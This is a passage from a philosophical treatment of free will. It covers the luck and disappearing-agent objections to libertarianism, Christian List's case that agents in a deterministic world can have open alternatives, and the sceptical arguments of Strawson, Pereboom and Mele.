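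If a free choice required actually using such a power, so that an earlier free choice guaranteed the later one, nobody could ever choose freely. Each earlier choice would need a still earlier free choice to guarantee it, and nobody has been making choices forever. The same problem would arise under determinism, because a person in a deterministic world also has to make a first choice.

Franklin's argument succeeds against the claim that any chance before a choice must remove control. However, he focuses on where chance falls, and the amount of chance also matters. If all of Alice's reasons strongly favoured telling the truth and she still lied in a third of the replays, she would seem to have less control than someone who lied in one replay out of a thousand, even though the chance falls in the same place.

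### The disappearing agent

Pereboom thinks his disappearing-agent objection is the deepest problem for views like Kane's and Franklin's, on which only events cause actions. When a person's motives are equally strong, nothing about her seems to settle which decision she makes. The objection also applies when her motives are unequal, because motives that gave one decision a probability of 0.7 would still not settle whether she makes it.

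Mark Balaguer replies with the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he wants to marry Robbi Anna, and moving to New York, where he wants to star on Broadway. If God replayed the decision a hundred times, Ralph would choose each option about fifty times, but every time Ralph himself would choose, consciously and on purpose. Balaguer thinks no one could ask for more control than this in a torn decision.

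Randolph Clarke similarly argues that nothing before the decision settles it, but making the decision does, and Ralph is the one who makes it. Pereboom answers that settling a decision is an exercise of control, which these theories explain as a kind of causing. A decision does not cause itself, and the only available causes, Ralph's competing desires and beliefs, leave both outcomes open.

Other defenders appeal to ordinary ways of speaking. Mele points out that it is Sam who sinks a free throw, not Sam's intentions and skills. Laura Ekstrom says that a writer settles how to spend her afternoon by deciding, for reasons, to work on her paper. Pereboom does not object to these descriptions. But if only events are causes, then events in Sam or the writer make the descriptions true, and those events leave the outcome unsettled.

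One could also look for an event or state that plays the agent's role, and David Velleman proposes the desire to act on the best reasons. That desire can settle a choice between a strong reason and a weak one, but it can't settle Ralph's, because his reasons for staying and for moving are equally good.

Pereboom ranks his objection above the luck argument because he thinks that an agent who was herself a cause could settle what she did even if her double, with the same past, did something else. His condition for determined agents to settle what they do is that their reasons cause the act and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. But Ralph seems to meet this condition if he moves to New York because he wants to star on Broadway, even though his decision was undetermined. If settling requires more in Ralph's case, the condition needs amending, and it is not obvious that determined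 agents would meet the amended version.

The objection also gives little support to claim B about agency. Pereboom considers a broader version, aimed at every theory on which only events cause actions, and judges it weaker because it needs a case of perfect balance. Determinists can say that such cases hardly ever arise, and that a person in one could use a mental equivalent of throwing dice. A shopper who picks one of two identical tins this way has still acted.

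### Why compatibilists face the problem too

Compatibilists have often used these arguments against libertarians, but most compatibilists now face the same problem. They believe we have free will but don't claim to know that determinism is true. To be consistent, they must hold that free will is compatible with both determinism and indeterminism. Mackie calls this two-way compatibilism, and Cyr calls it super-compatibilism.

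Mackie thinks that every compatibilist should accept it, because it would be absurd to think that every undetermined event destroys freedom. For example, it might be undetermined whether a person's parents ever meet. In another example, Alan decides to buy a book, although there was a genuine chance that he would drop dead before making up his mind. That chance doesn't make his decision any less free.

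The harder cases are undetermined choices, such as Jane's. A compatibilist who says that this kind of chance always removes freedom can't be confident that people often act freely, because nobody knows how much of it there is in human decisions. Mackie also rejects Ayer's idea that widespread chance in our choices would make us behave like lunatics. The undetermined alternatives might all be sensible, and one might simply be to put off the decision.

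The other option is to accept that people can choose freely despite such chance. Mackie argues that this position is consistent. Compatibilists can say that Jane acts freely because she has good reasons for what she does and is not coerced, manipulated or compelled, whether or not her choice was determined. They can then no longer object to libertarianism on the grounds that undetermined choices are never free, but they can still deny that freedom requires such choices.

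Cyr similarly holds that a free act may be undetermined, but that being undetermined never makes it freer. He takes this to be what the luck argument really shows. Chance gives a person more possible futures but no more power over which one comes about. That weakens the case for libertarianism, but it does not support the view that freedom requires determinism.

Neil Levy, in *The luck problem for compatibilists*, argues that compatibilists face a problem with luck at the time of action even if everything that causes the act is determined. He considers this problem, taken alone, less serious than the one libertarians face, but he argues that it undermines the compatibilist answer to constitutive luck, which is luck in being the kind of person one is. If Levy is right, determinism doesn't protect anyone from luck, so avoiding luck can't be a reason for requiring determinism.

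### How much chance control can bear

In one of Cyr's examples, an assassin named Sassy shoots and kills her target, although there was a 20% chance that a gust of wind would make her miss. Hardly anyone would say that this chance deprived her of control over the killing. Cyr then moves the chance back to her decision, supposing that her judgement about what to do made it very likely, but not certain, that she would decide to shoot. This doesn't seem to remove her control either. He doubts that raising the probability of an act from 99.9% to 100% could give a person enough control to be free.

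A calculation shows how chance in the parts of an agent can leave very little in the whole. Suppose that an animal has to flee or stay, and that $n$ units in its nervous system each signal one option. The animal does what the majority signal. Call a signal right if it matches the option that the animal's motives and perceptions favour, and let each unit be right with an objective chance of 0.6, independently of the others. For odd $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

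$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

With 101 units, the average number of right signals is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. A wrong majority means 50 or fewer right signals, which is about two standard deviations below the average. With 1,001 units, the average is 600.6 and the standard deviation is about 15.5, so a wrong majority is more than six standard deviations below the average.

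| Number of units | Majority right, independent noise | Majority right, shared disturbance on 10% of occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 94% |
| 1,001 | all but less than one time in a billion | 96% |

Durham (2018), in *Emergent deterministic systems*, describes a similar effect in physics. He considers two small solids, each with three places to hold energy, that share six units at random. Of the 462 equally likely arrangements, 100 give the solids equal shares and only 28 give the first solid all the energy. In solids of realistic size, the energy is almost always shared in proportion to their sizes, with departures too small to measure. He adds that choice depends on such regularity, because there is little point in choosing carrots for dinner if they might turn into a potato on the plate.

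The last column of the table shows the effect of correlated noise. On one occasion in ten, a shared disturbance makes all the units give the same signal, which is right with probability 0.6. On the other nine, the units are independent. Each unit is still right 60% of the time, but on 4% of occasions the disturbance makes all of them wrong together, and adding more units can't reduce that figure. If the disturbance were present on every occasion, 1,001 units would be no more reliable than one. The benefit of large numbers therefore depends on how independent the errors are, which varies with how the particular nervous system works.

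The calculation also assumes that each unit is more likely to signal the right option. If the animal's motives are perfectly balanced, each unit signals each option with probability 0.5, and the majority is as random as a single unit. Ralph is in this position, so averaging doesn't answer the disappearing-agent objection in his case. But chance can't make him act against what he wants on balance, because his motives favour neither option.

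An animal with 1,001 independent units is almost certain to do what its motives favour, even though every unit is noisy. In practice, no one could distinguish its behaviour from that of an animal whose motives fully determined its acts. It would be strange if only the second animal were an agent. A seizure can be fully determined and still be outside a person's control. Control therefore depends on how reliably acts follow from motives and perceptions, and determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

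## Open choices at the level of agents in a deterministic world

Christian List holds that people can do otherwise, in the strong sense that incompatibilists demand, even if physics is deterministic. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), he rejects both the conditional analysis of "can" and its dispositional successor as too weak. He adapts a test from Keith Lehrer. Suppose that a man is not trying to leave a room, and that if he doesn't try, he can't leave. Then he can't leave, but it may still be true that he would leave if he tried. So "he can leave" does not mean "he would leave if he tried". List concludes that free will requires more than one course of action to be unconditionally possible for the agent.

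Incompatibilists reason that if determinism is true, only one future is physically possible, and so an agent can do only one thing. List accepts the first step, which follows from the definition of determinism. But he thinks the second needs a *linking assumption* that if only one future is physically possible, the agent has only one possible course of action. He rejects it because a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under a coarser one.

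### When two levels mesh

*Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (Butterfield 2012) gives a simple framework for comparing levels. The state space $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of all micro-states a system could be in. A map $T$ takes each micro-state to exactly one successor a step later, so the micro-dynamics is deterministic. A partition divides $\mathbb{S}$ into cells $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that do not overlap and together cover the space. Each cell is a macro-state.

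Write $T(C_i)$ for the set of successors of the micro-states in $C_i$. The two levels *mesh* if, for every cell $C_i$, there is a single cell $C_j$ such that

$$T(C_i) \subseteq C_j.$$

If the levels mesh, the present macro-state fixes the next one. Otherwise, micro-states in at least one cell evolve into different cells, so the same macro-state can have more than one successor. The macro-dynamics is then indeterministic even though the micro-dynamics is deterministic.

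Physics has examples of levels that mesh and levels that do not. If the macro-states record only a conserved quantity, such as total energy, the levels mesh trivially because the system never changes macro-state. The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow are a more interesting case, although the meshing may last only for a time and fail for a small class of micro-states. The levels fail to mesh in pilot-wave theory, a deterministic interpretation of quantum mechanics, and this failure produces the usual quantum probabilities.

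A process that is random at one level can also be deterministic at another. Atoms strike a grain of pollen at random, so its path is unpredictable, but the probability distribution for its position can evolve deterministically. So we can't infer from determinism at one level alone whether another level is deterministic.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a woman is deciding what to drink. Four micro-states, numbered 1 to 4, make up the macro-state "deliberating". If she is in micro-state 1, 2 or 3, the laws of physics lead to her making tea. If she is in micro-state 4, they lead to her making coffee:

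$$T(1),\, T(2),\, T(3) \in \text{tea}, \qquad T(4) \in \text{coffee}.$$

The micro-states in "deliberating" have successors in two different cells, so the levels do not mesh. Given only that she is deliberating, she may make either drink. If the four micro-states have equal weight, the probability of tea is 3/4 and that of coffee is 1/4. The weights are an extra assumption, since the map and the partition determine only which acts are open.

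If we split the macro-state into {1, 2, 3} and {4}, each new macro-state leads to only one drink, so the openness disappears even though the physics is unchanged. Merging "tea" and "coffee" into a single macro-state, "hot drink", also removes the openness.

| Macro-states | What can come next |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, tea, coffee | tea or coffee |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4}, tea, coffee | tea from {1, 2, 3}; coffee from {4} |
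| {1, 2, 3, 4}, hot drink | a hot drink |

Splitting a cell can also move the openness to an earlier time. Suppose the woman was walking into the kitchen a moment before, in micro-state 5 or 6, where $T(5) = 3$ and $T(6) = 4$. Before the split, walking in could lead only to deliberating. After the split, it can lead to {1, 2, 3} or to {4}, so the levels still don't mesh. To make them mesh, we would have to split "walking in" as well, then whatever came before it, and so on. The final set of macro-states would have to distinguish any two micro-states that ever lead to different acts.

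### What an agent can do

List applies this to people by taking the macro-states to be *agential states*. An agential state is the state of an agent and her large-scale surroundings, as our best theory of human agency describes them. A mapping $\sigma$ assigns an agential state to each physical state, and many physical states can share the same one. Applying $\sigma$ at each moment turns a physical history of the world into an agential history.

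Let $g$ be the actual agential history and $g_t$ the part of it up to time $t$. In List's definition, it is agentially possible at $t$ for someone to do $X$ if there is an agential history $g'$ such that

$$g'_t = g_t \quad\text{and she does } X \text{ after } t \text{ in } g'.$$

An agential history is possible only if it corresponds to some physically possible history, so an agential possibility never requires breaking the laws of nature. In the example, the woman can make either tea or coffee, provided that micro-state 4 and at least one of the other three micro-states can follow the same agential past.

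This proviso makes the definition stricter than the framework alone suggests. Suppose micro-states 1, 2 and 3 arise only after she has slept well, and micro-state 4 only after she has slept badly. The levels still don't mesh, because "deliberating" can lead to either drink. But her agential past includes how she slept, so only one drink is agentially possible.

In another respect, the definition is too generous. A person's present state could be realised by a vast number of micro-states, and a few of these might lead, through a freak coincidence among her particles, to her fingers playing a sonata she has never learned. We would not say that she can play it. List acknowledges that a person's present state may be consistent with outcomes over which she has too little control. He mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggested amendment that someone is able to do $X$ only if it is agentially possible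 *and* she would succeed if she tried. List sets it aside for simplicity, but his view seems to need it. If so, the conditional analysis returns as part of the account of what people can do.

### Why ask at the level of agents

The formal result shows that physical determinism is consistent with agential indeterminism, but it does not show that agential possibility is what we care about when we ask what someone could have done. List offers two reasons for thinking it is.

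One comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which speakers often leave unstated. In her example, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher tells him that the question makes no sense, because the murderer could not have acted otherwise given the whole situation, including all his dispositions. Kratzer replies that the philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who meant to hold only certain aspects of the situation fixed. List thinks that people who say Brutus could have spared Caesar likewise mean "in view of his capacities as an agent", not in view of the full physical history of the world.

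His main reason concerns science. List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, sets it out as an argument with two premises:

1. Our best explanations of human behaviour depict people as agents with goals, alternatives to choose from and causal control over their actions. This picture is indispensable and compatible with the rest of science.
2. If our best explanations of something cannot do without certain properties, and those properties are compatible with the rest of science, we are provisionally justified in taking them to be real.

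We are therefore provisionally justified in believing that people have alternatives. Physicists believe in electrons for the same sort of reason. List also compares free will with unemployment, which is real even though it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

In one of his examples, he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. It would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but easy once we suppose that each driver understood the request and had a reason to comply. This is a good argument for believing in goals, beliefs and intentions. It is less clear whether it also supports open alternatives, because the drivers' reasons would explain the journeys just as well if they fully determined where the drivers went.

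To argue that agents have alternatives, List relies on decision theory and game theory, which represent an agent as choosing from a set of options. Adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict even if the agent never chooses it. List argues that this effect makes little sense unless the agent could have chosen that option. He adds that standard descriptive theories allow people to act against their own preferences, so even all of someone's beliefs and preferences together do not determine her choice.

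Gideon Rosen suggested that the theories need only options that the agent *believes* she has. List replies that decision theorists distinguish the options available to a person from her "consideration set", the ones she attends to, so they cannot regard all options as imaginary. That is a fair answer to Rosen, but List has not excluded another reading of "available". A route may be available to a driver simply because he would reach the station if he took it. Decision theorists can compare routes that are available in this sense without assuming that the driver's psychology leaves open which one he will take.

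List's view therefore depends on whether psychology turns out to be deterministic. He says that a deterministic psychology would refute the kind of free will he defends, but he thinks one is unlikely, since research has shown at most that genes, upbringing and social background affect the probability of a person's choices. In the example, if psychologists found that micro-state 4 differs from the others by a faint craving for coffee, the best theory of agency would split the cell, and the woman would turn out to have had only one option.

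List is less worried about a reduction of psychology to physics, which he doubts is feasible because countless physical states can realise the same mental state. Butterfield rejects this common argument, holding that physicists could derive a psychological law even if they had to define its terms by long lists of physical alternatives. Their disagreement does not affect the formal result that the levels can fail to mesh whether or not one reduces to the other. Butterfield recommends List's view as an application of that result.

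### Mental causes as difference-makers

On List's account, free will also requires that a person's intentions cause her actions, and agency arguably requires this too. Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens both. If a person's brain state is enough to make her arm go up, her decision to raise it seems to play no part in causing the movement.

List and Peter Menzies answered Kim in 2009 with an account of causes as difference-makers. On this account, $C$ causes $E$ if two conditions hold:

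- in the possible worlds most like ours where $C$ occurs, $E$ occurs;
- in the possible worlds most like ours where $C$ does not occur, $E$ does not occur.

A more detailed description of what happened can be a worse description of the cause. Butterfield's example is a bull that becomes enraged when it sees a matador's red cape. The cape is crimson, but if it had not been, it might well have been another shade of red, and the bull would have been just as angry. The cause of its anger is therefore that it saw red, rather than that it saw crimson.

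The same reasoning applies to the woman in the kitchen once she intends to make tea. Suppose that neural state $n_1$ realises her intention, but that $n_2$ or $n_3$ could also have realised it. If she had not intended to make tea, she would not have made it. If her brain had not been in $n_1$, it would probably have been in $n_2$ or $n_3$, and she would still have made tea. So her intention, rather than $n_1$, made the difference to whether she made tea. List and Menzies call this kind of causation *realization-insensitive*.

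The result depends on which worlds are most like ours. If, without $n_1$, she would most likely have had no intention to make tea at all, then $n_1$ also makes a difference. Butterfield therefore treats realization-insensitivity as an assumption, one we have good reason to believe in many actual cases. He also reports an argument by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober that does not rely on comparing worlds. In their argument, we test whether an intention causes a movement by changing the intention while holding fixed anything that might cause both. We cannot coherently change the intention while holding fixed the brain state that realises it, so nobody can object that the intention fails this test.

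List uses the difference-making account to respond to Benjamin Libet's experiments of 1983. Libet and his colleagues found that when people moved a limb voluntarily, preparatory brain activity began before they reported any conscious intention to move. List argues that this activity is not the difference-making cause of the movement, partly because people can still call off the movement after the activity has begun. He regards the activity as part of the physical mechanism that carries out voluntary actions.

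Both conditions for being a difference-maker can hold without open alternatives, in a world where physics, and even psychology, is deterministic. A spider's hunger could make the difference to whether it runs across the web even if the spider had only one option. If the account is right, it supports claim A, that agency is compatible with determinism, whether or not List is right that people in a deterministic world could do otherwise.

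### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The most common objection to List is that agential possibility only reflects what we don't know. If the woman is in micro-state 2, she will make tea, and anyone who knew her micro-state could predict it. In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) compare her to someone playing a simple video game. Different strings of code could produce the same scene, and the code now running leads to only one outcome, but the player thinks she can bring about either of two. They say that if she learned this, she would rightly conclude that she never had a genuine alternative.

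List replies that the objection only repeats that the world is deterministic at the micro-level, which he has already granted. Macro-level indeterminism means that the macro-state does not determine what happens next, regardless of what anyone knows. He adds that we normally take the possibilities described in chemistry or biology to be real, and thinks it would be a double standard to treat those described in the human sciences differently. Finally, there may be no fundamental level that settles whether the world is deterministic. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless hierarchy of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent.

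List is right that agential possibility does not depend on anyone's ignorance. An observer who knew every micro-state would agree that "deliberating" is compatible with both drinks. But the observer would also agree that "a shuffled pack of cards" is compatible with any card being on top. If the ace of spades is already on top, a player who draws the top card has no real chance of drawing any other card. To explain why the woman can choose either drink when the player can draw only the ace, List has to say that no finer description of her matters to what she can do. His reply therefore depends on his argument that the agential level is the right one for questions about ability.

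Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, puts the objection in terms of probabilities. In his model, a physical system starts in state 0, 1 or 2 and remains there for three time steps. An agent's state depends on the physical state in the following way:

| Physical state | Initial probability | Agent's state at steps 1 and 2 | Agent's state at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
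| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An agent in state 1 at the second step has a probability of $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ of moving to state 0 and $0.625$ of staying in state 1. These figures seem to support List, but Gebharter argues that they could at most explain why an agent *feels* free, by representing what she doesn't know. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws fix which physical state the system is in, so that state should have probability 1, which leaves only one possible agential history.

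The calculation is correct, but determinism doesn't justify the last step. At any moment, the world is in some particular physical state whether or not determinism is true. Determinism fixes how each state develops, so in the model the probabilities of later physical states *given* earlier ones are all 0 or 1. Giving the actual starting state probability 1 amounts to holding the entire physical past fixed when asking what the agent can do. List denies that we should do this, and the model provides no independent reason to.

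### The Consequence Argument across levels

Christian List claims that the Consequence Argument involves a category mistake, because it takes a notion of what agents can do and applies it to propositions about physics. Cyr and Gilley reply that the idea of having a choice about a physical fact is coherent. For example, if someone put an electron in the collider at CERN by pressing a button, she may well have had a choice about whether it was there.

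Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, builds a version of the consequence argument in List's own framework. He objects that List's definition begs the question by assuming that only the agential past, not the physical past, limits what an agent can do. Birch does not define which agential histories are open to an agent. He pairs each physical history with an agential one, calls each pair a world, and adds a *bridging principle* that a world is open to an agent only if its agential history is open to her and its physical history matches the actual one up to the present.

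Let $H$ describe the first physical state of the universe, $L$ the laws of physics, $\Psi$ the mapping from physical to agential histories, and $A$ something the agent does. Determinism and the mapping together give

$$\Box\big((H \wedge L \wedge \Psi) \rightarrow A\big).$$

Birch defines $\mathbf{N}p$ to mean that $p$ is true in every world open to the agent. His premises are that the past ($\mathbf{N}H$), the laws ($\mathbf{N}L$) and the mapping ($\mathbf{N}\Psi$) are all fixed. Three applications of Beta then yield $\mathbf{N}A$, so the agent could not have done otherwise. Beta is valid on this definition, because if $p$ and $p \rightarrow q$ are both true in every open world, so is $q$.

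The argument shows that incompatibilists can make their case without a category mistake. But the bridging principle assumes as much as List's definition does, because it stipulates that nothing is open to an agent if it would have required a different physical past, which is what List denies. Birch recognises that a compatibilist could reject the principle, but he thinks many will not want to, because they accept that nobody can do what is physically impossible.

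"Physically impossible" can mean two things. Throwing a stone faster than light is physically impossible because it breaks a law. If the woman is in micro-state 2, her making coffee is physically impossible only in the sense that her actual micro-state leads to something else. Making coffee would break no law, and she would do it if she were in micro-state 4. Without accepting the bridging principle, List can agree that nobody has the power to do something that breaks a law.

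Cyr and Gilley point out that this reply requires List to give up the fixity of the past, as Saunders and Loewer do. A world where the woman makes coffee obeys the same laws as ours and has the same agential past, so its earlier physical states must differ from ours. Cyr and Gilley conclude that List has found no easy way around the old dispute, and that he still needs a reason for holding only some of the facts fixed. They are right about the dispute, but List's argument from indispensability is meant to supply the missing reason, and it remains to be settled whether that argument is good enough.

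### Explaining behaviour and justifying blame

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, accepts that List's model is coherent and that the human sciences need a notion of choice among options. But he argues that List does not address the traditional problem, which is whether people have the kind of control that would make it fair to hold them responsible. Decision theorists try to explain people's actions in terms of their goals, not to show that anyone deserves blame, so the alternatives their theories require may differ from those required for blame.

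List might answer that everyday psychology is also a successful theory, and that it links blame to the ability to do otherwise. Wright replies that this would establish at most the free will we need to *explain* how people behave, including their practice of blaming one another. That may not be enough to justify the practice. Historians can explain witch trials by what people believed about witches, without supposing that witches existed.

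List says that his concern is whether we have free will, not when people are responsible, but he does appeal to how we hold people responsible. If physicists announced next week that the universe is deterministic, he says, we would not release all murderers from prison. But we do excuse people when their psychology left them only one course of action. This suggests that everyday judgements of responsibility depend on agential possibility rather than physical possibility. It does not refute an incompatibilist who thinks that those judgements would be mistaken in a deterministic world.

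Wright's objection has much less force against List's view as an account of agency. Whether a spider acts when it runs towards a fly plausibly depends on how best to explain its behaviour. List says his conclusion is similar to Steward's, since both think agency requires some form of indeterminism. But Steward requires that the past and the laws leave the act open, whereas List requires only that the agential past leave it open. If List is right, agents can have the openness they need in a deterministic world, and claim C, that agency requires physical indeterminism, is false.

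### Luck at the level of agents

List makes free will depend on agential indeterminism, so he faces a problem that most compatibilists avoid. Alfred Mele and Gregg Caruso both raised it in 2020. If the woman's whole psychological history is compatible with her making either tea or coffee, nothing in her psychology seems to explain why she made one rather than the other. The luck argument against libertarians then applies to her, even though her physical state determined what she would do.

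List answers by distinguishing what is possible for an agent from what she endorses, a distinction he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz. Martin Luther is supposed to have said "here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. On List's view, Luther could have taken it back, but refusing was the only option that fitted his beliefs and values, and so the only one he could fully endorse. His refusal was not a fluke, although his earlier psychological history did not make it inevitable. List concludes that Luther lacked the ability to do otherwise *with endorsement*.

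List holds that a person controls her choice of $A$ if she endorses $A$ and chooses it on that basis, another choice was possible, and her intention was a difference-making cause of what she did. He adds that agential indeterminism means having options and should not be confused with randomness.

This works well for Luther, but it makes the ability to do otherwise look less valuable. Suppose the woman prefers tea. In micro-states 1, 2 and 3 she makes tea, and in micro-state 4 she makes coffee in spite of her preference, so the alternative that is supposed to help make her free is a lapse. Steward doubted that Joe should want the power to decide against everything he had reason to do, and it is no clearer why the woman should want the power to act against her preference.

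Suppose instead that she likes both drinks equally. She can then endorse either, but nothing at the agential level settles which she chooses. Her intention makes the difference to which drink she pours, but whether her micro-state is 4 or one of the others makes the difference to which intention she forms. Pereboom aimed his disappearing-agent objection at undetermined decisions like Ralph's, but it arises here even though physics is deterministic. Calling the openness "having options" does not remove the objection, particularly since List allows that agential histories can have probabilities.

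She can still have control despite this problem, because control depends on how reliably her acts follow from what she wants. If a thousand micro-states could realise her present state, in which she prefers tea, and 999 of them lead to her making tea, then on List's view the remaining one gives her the ability to do otherwise. If that one also led to tea, she would lose the ability, but it is hard to see what reason she had to want it.

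## The view that neither determinism nor chance gives free will

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody deserves praise or blame, whether or not determinism is true. Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends it with a single argument about how people come to be the way they are. Pereboom combines several. He uses stories about manipulation to argue that determinism rules out the free will that desert requires, and the disappearing-agent objection to argue that chance among events doesn't provide it either. He allows that undetermined agent-causes could have this free will, but thinks physics makes it very unlikely that we are such causes.

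### Strawson's regress

Strawson calls his argument the Basic Argument. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her values and preferences.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in some respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
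4. She could make such a choice only in the light of values and preferences she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those earlier values and preferences, so she must have chosen them too.
6. That choice required still earlier values and preferences, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

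Strawson accepts that people can change themselves. A selfish man may resolve to become generous and succeed. But Strawson argues that the man's wish to change and the persistence that made him succeed came from the way he already was, which he ultimately owed to heredity and early experience. If an undetermined event in his brain helped, he was no more responsible for that event than for his genes. This extends the luck argument from single decisions to the formation of character.

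Relaxing step 3 doesn't stop the regress, though the step may look too strict. A man can be to blame for becoming a drunk even if he never chose to become one and just had another glass each evening. But he had each glass because of how he was at the time, so one can still ask what made him responsible for being that way.

Strawson explains what "truly responsible" means with the story of heaven and hell. If people are truly responsible, it at least makes sense to suppose that it could be just to reward some with eternal bliss and punish others with eternal torment. Understanding the idea doesn't require believing the story, and many atheists have thought they were responsible in this way. In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson also gives a plainer definition, on which punishment can be fair without any practical justification, such as deterring other people.

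Strawson thinks this belief comes from ordinary experience. In his example, someone goes to a shop to buy a cake with her last ten pounds, and on the steps a collector is shaking a tin for Oxfam. It seems to her that what she does next is entirely up to her. Strawson thinks she would feel this even if she were convinced that determinism is true, or that the Basic Argument is sound.

Compatibilists usually reject step 2. Hobart, for example, held that we blame a man for his acts and not for making the character they came from. Strawson grants that, in an important compatibilist sense, people are fully responsible for what they do, and denies only that this amounts to heaven-and-hell responsibility. The two sides disagree mainly about whether ordinary blame involves this stronger notion. Strawson says heaven-and-hell responsibility is central to the Western moral tradition, and reports that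 in fifteen years only two of his students rejected the argument.

Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation. Gary Watson's discussion of a real murderer illustrates the conflict. The man ruthlessly killed two teenage boys, and people want to blame him without asking whether he chose his character. When they learn how terribly he was abused as a child, many become unsure. They may think he had to create himself to be responsible, or they may think the abuse damaged his capacity to respond to moral reasons. Strawson's argument depends on the first explanation, which the case doesn't establish.

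The regress therefore succeeds against heaven-and-hell responsibility, but not yet against everything people might mean by desert. McKenna objects in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that the demand to be the ultimate source of one's acts merely expresses the incompatibilist's intuition, so it can't be used to argue for that intuition. Pereboom accepts a very similar demand, but tries to support it with cases.

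### Four versions of Professor Plum

In Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He satisfies the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. No irresistible desire drives him, he acts in character, and he wants to have the desire he acts on. He would have decided differently if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and he usually follows moral reasons when his selfish reasons are weaker. The cases differ in what makes him reason as he does:

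- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by a radio-like device. They produce each of his mental states from moment to moment, including the reasoning that leads to the murder.
- **Case 2:** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons selfishly much of the time. They can't control him afterwards, but the programming and his circumstances determine that he will kill White.
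- **Case 3:** Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him rigorously to be just as selfish, when he was too young to resist. This training and his circumstances determine that he will kill White.
- **Case 4:** Plum grew up normally in a world where physics determines everything, and he is just as selfish as in the other cases.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control his every thought. He argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next. A delay between the programming and the murder shouldn't make Plum responsible, and neither should replacing the scientists with parents, or the parents with the ordinary causes of a deterministic world. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else whose acts are determined.

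He also argues that Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases because factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. If this is right, compatibilists can't solve the problem by adding another condition to their theories, because the neuroscientists could make Plum satisfy it too.

### Mele's zygote

Alfred Mele presents the zygote argument in his book *Free Will and Luck* (2006). A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, and works out that a zygote with a particular arrangement of atoms, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles the zygote, Mary gives birth to Ernie, and Diana does not interfere after conception.

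Ernie grows up to have excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act would be best and performs it, causing the event Diana wanted. No value that he was unable to give up plays any part in his motivation. The argument has two premises:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between Ernie and someone who came from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.

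It follows that nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible. Mele is agnostic about compatibilism and doesn't claim that the argument refutes it.

### Looking for a difference

McKenna distinguishes two ways for compatibilists to reply to such arguments. Compatibilists who give a *soft-line reply* accept that the manipulated person isn't responsible but say that he differs in some relevant way from an ordinary person whose acts are determined. Those who give a *hard-line reply* deny any relevant difference and challenge the claim that the manipulated person isn't responsible.

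The soft line is most plausible for Case 1. Demetriou (2012), in *Free Will Fundamentals*, argues that Pereboom leaves the causal relations in this case unclear, and that the manipulation undermines Plum's agency on every reading that makes him seem not to be responsible. In an ordinary person, a thought leads to further thoughts and eventually to a decision. If scientists produce every one of Plum's states directly, his earlier thoughts may have no effect on his later ones, just as one frame of a film doesn't cause the next. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) gives a similar reply. If either is right, Plum doesn't act in Case 1, so he doesn't murder anyone, and the case gives no reason to doubt the responsibility of people who do act.

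In 2014, Pereboom changed the case so that the scientists only influence Plum's reasoning, much as stubbing a toe or hearing that his team lost might. Plum is clearly still an agent in this version, but it is less obvious that he isn't responsible.

Other soft-line replies appeal to history. John Martin Fischer thinks that to be responsible, a person must own the process by which he reasons, roughly by having come to regard himself as an agent whom others may fairly blame. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom explains that Fischer therefore counts Plum as responsible when the design occurs at the start of his life, but not when scientists control him directly. Pereboom replies that Plum can own his reasoning as much in Case 1 as in Case 2. McKenna thinks the problem is general, because an incompatibilist can usually construct a new case that includes whatever history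 a compatibilist requires.

Ernie has such a history. Nobody bypassed his reasoning or implanted values in an existing person, and he acquired his outlook by growing up among other people. The only obvious remaining difference is that Diana planned his act and had the power to ensure it. Some compatibilists think this difference is significant, and *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* also contains an argument against the premise that there is no significant difference.

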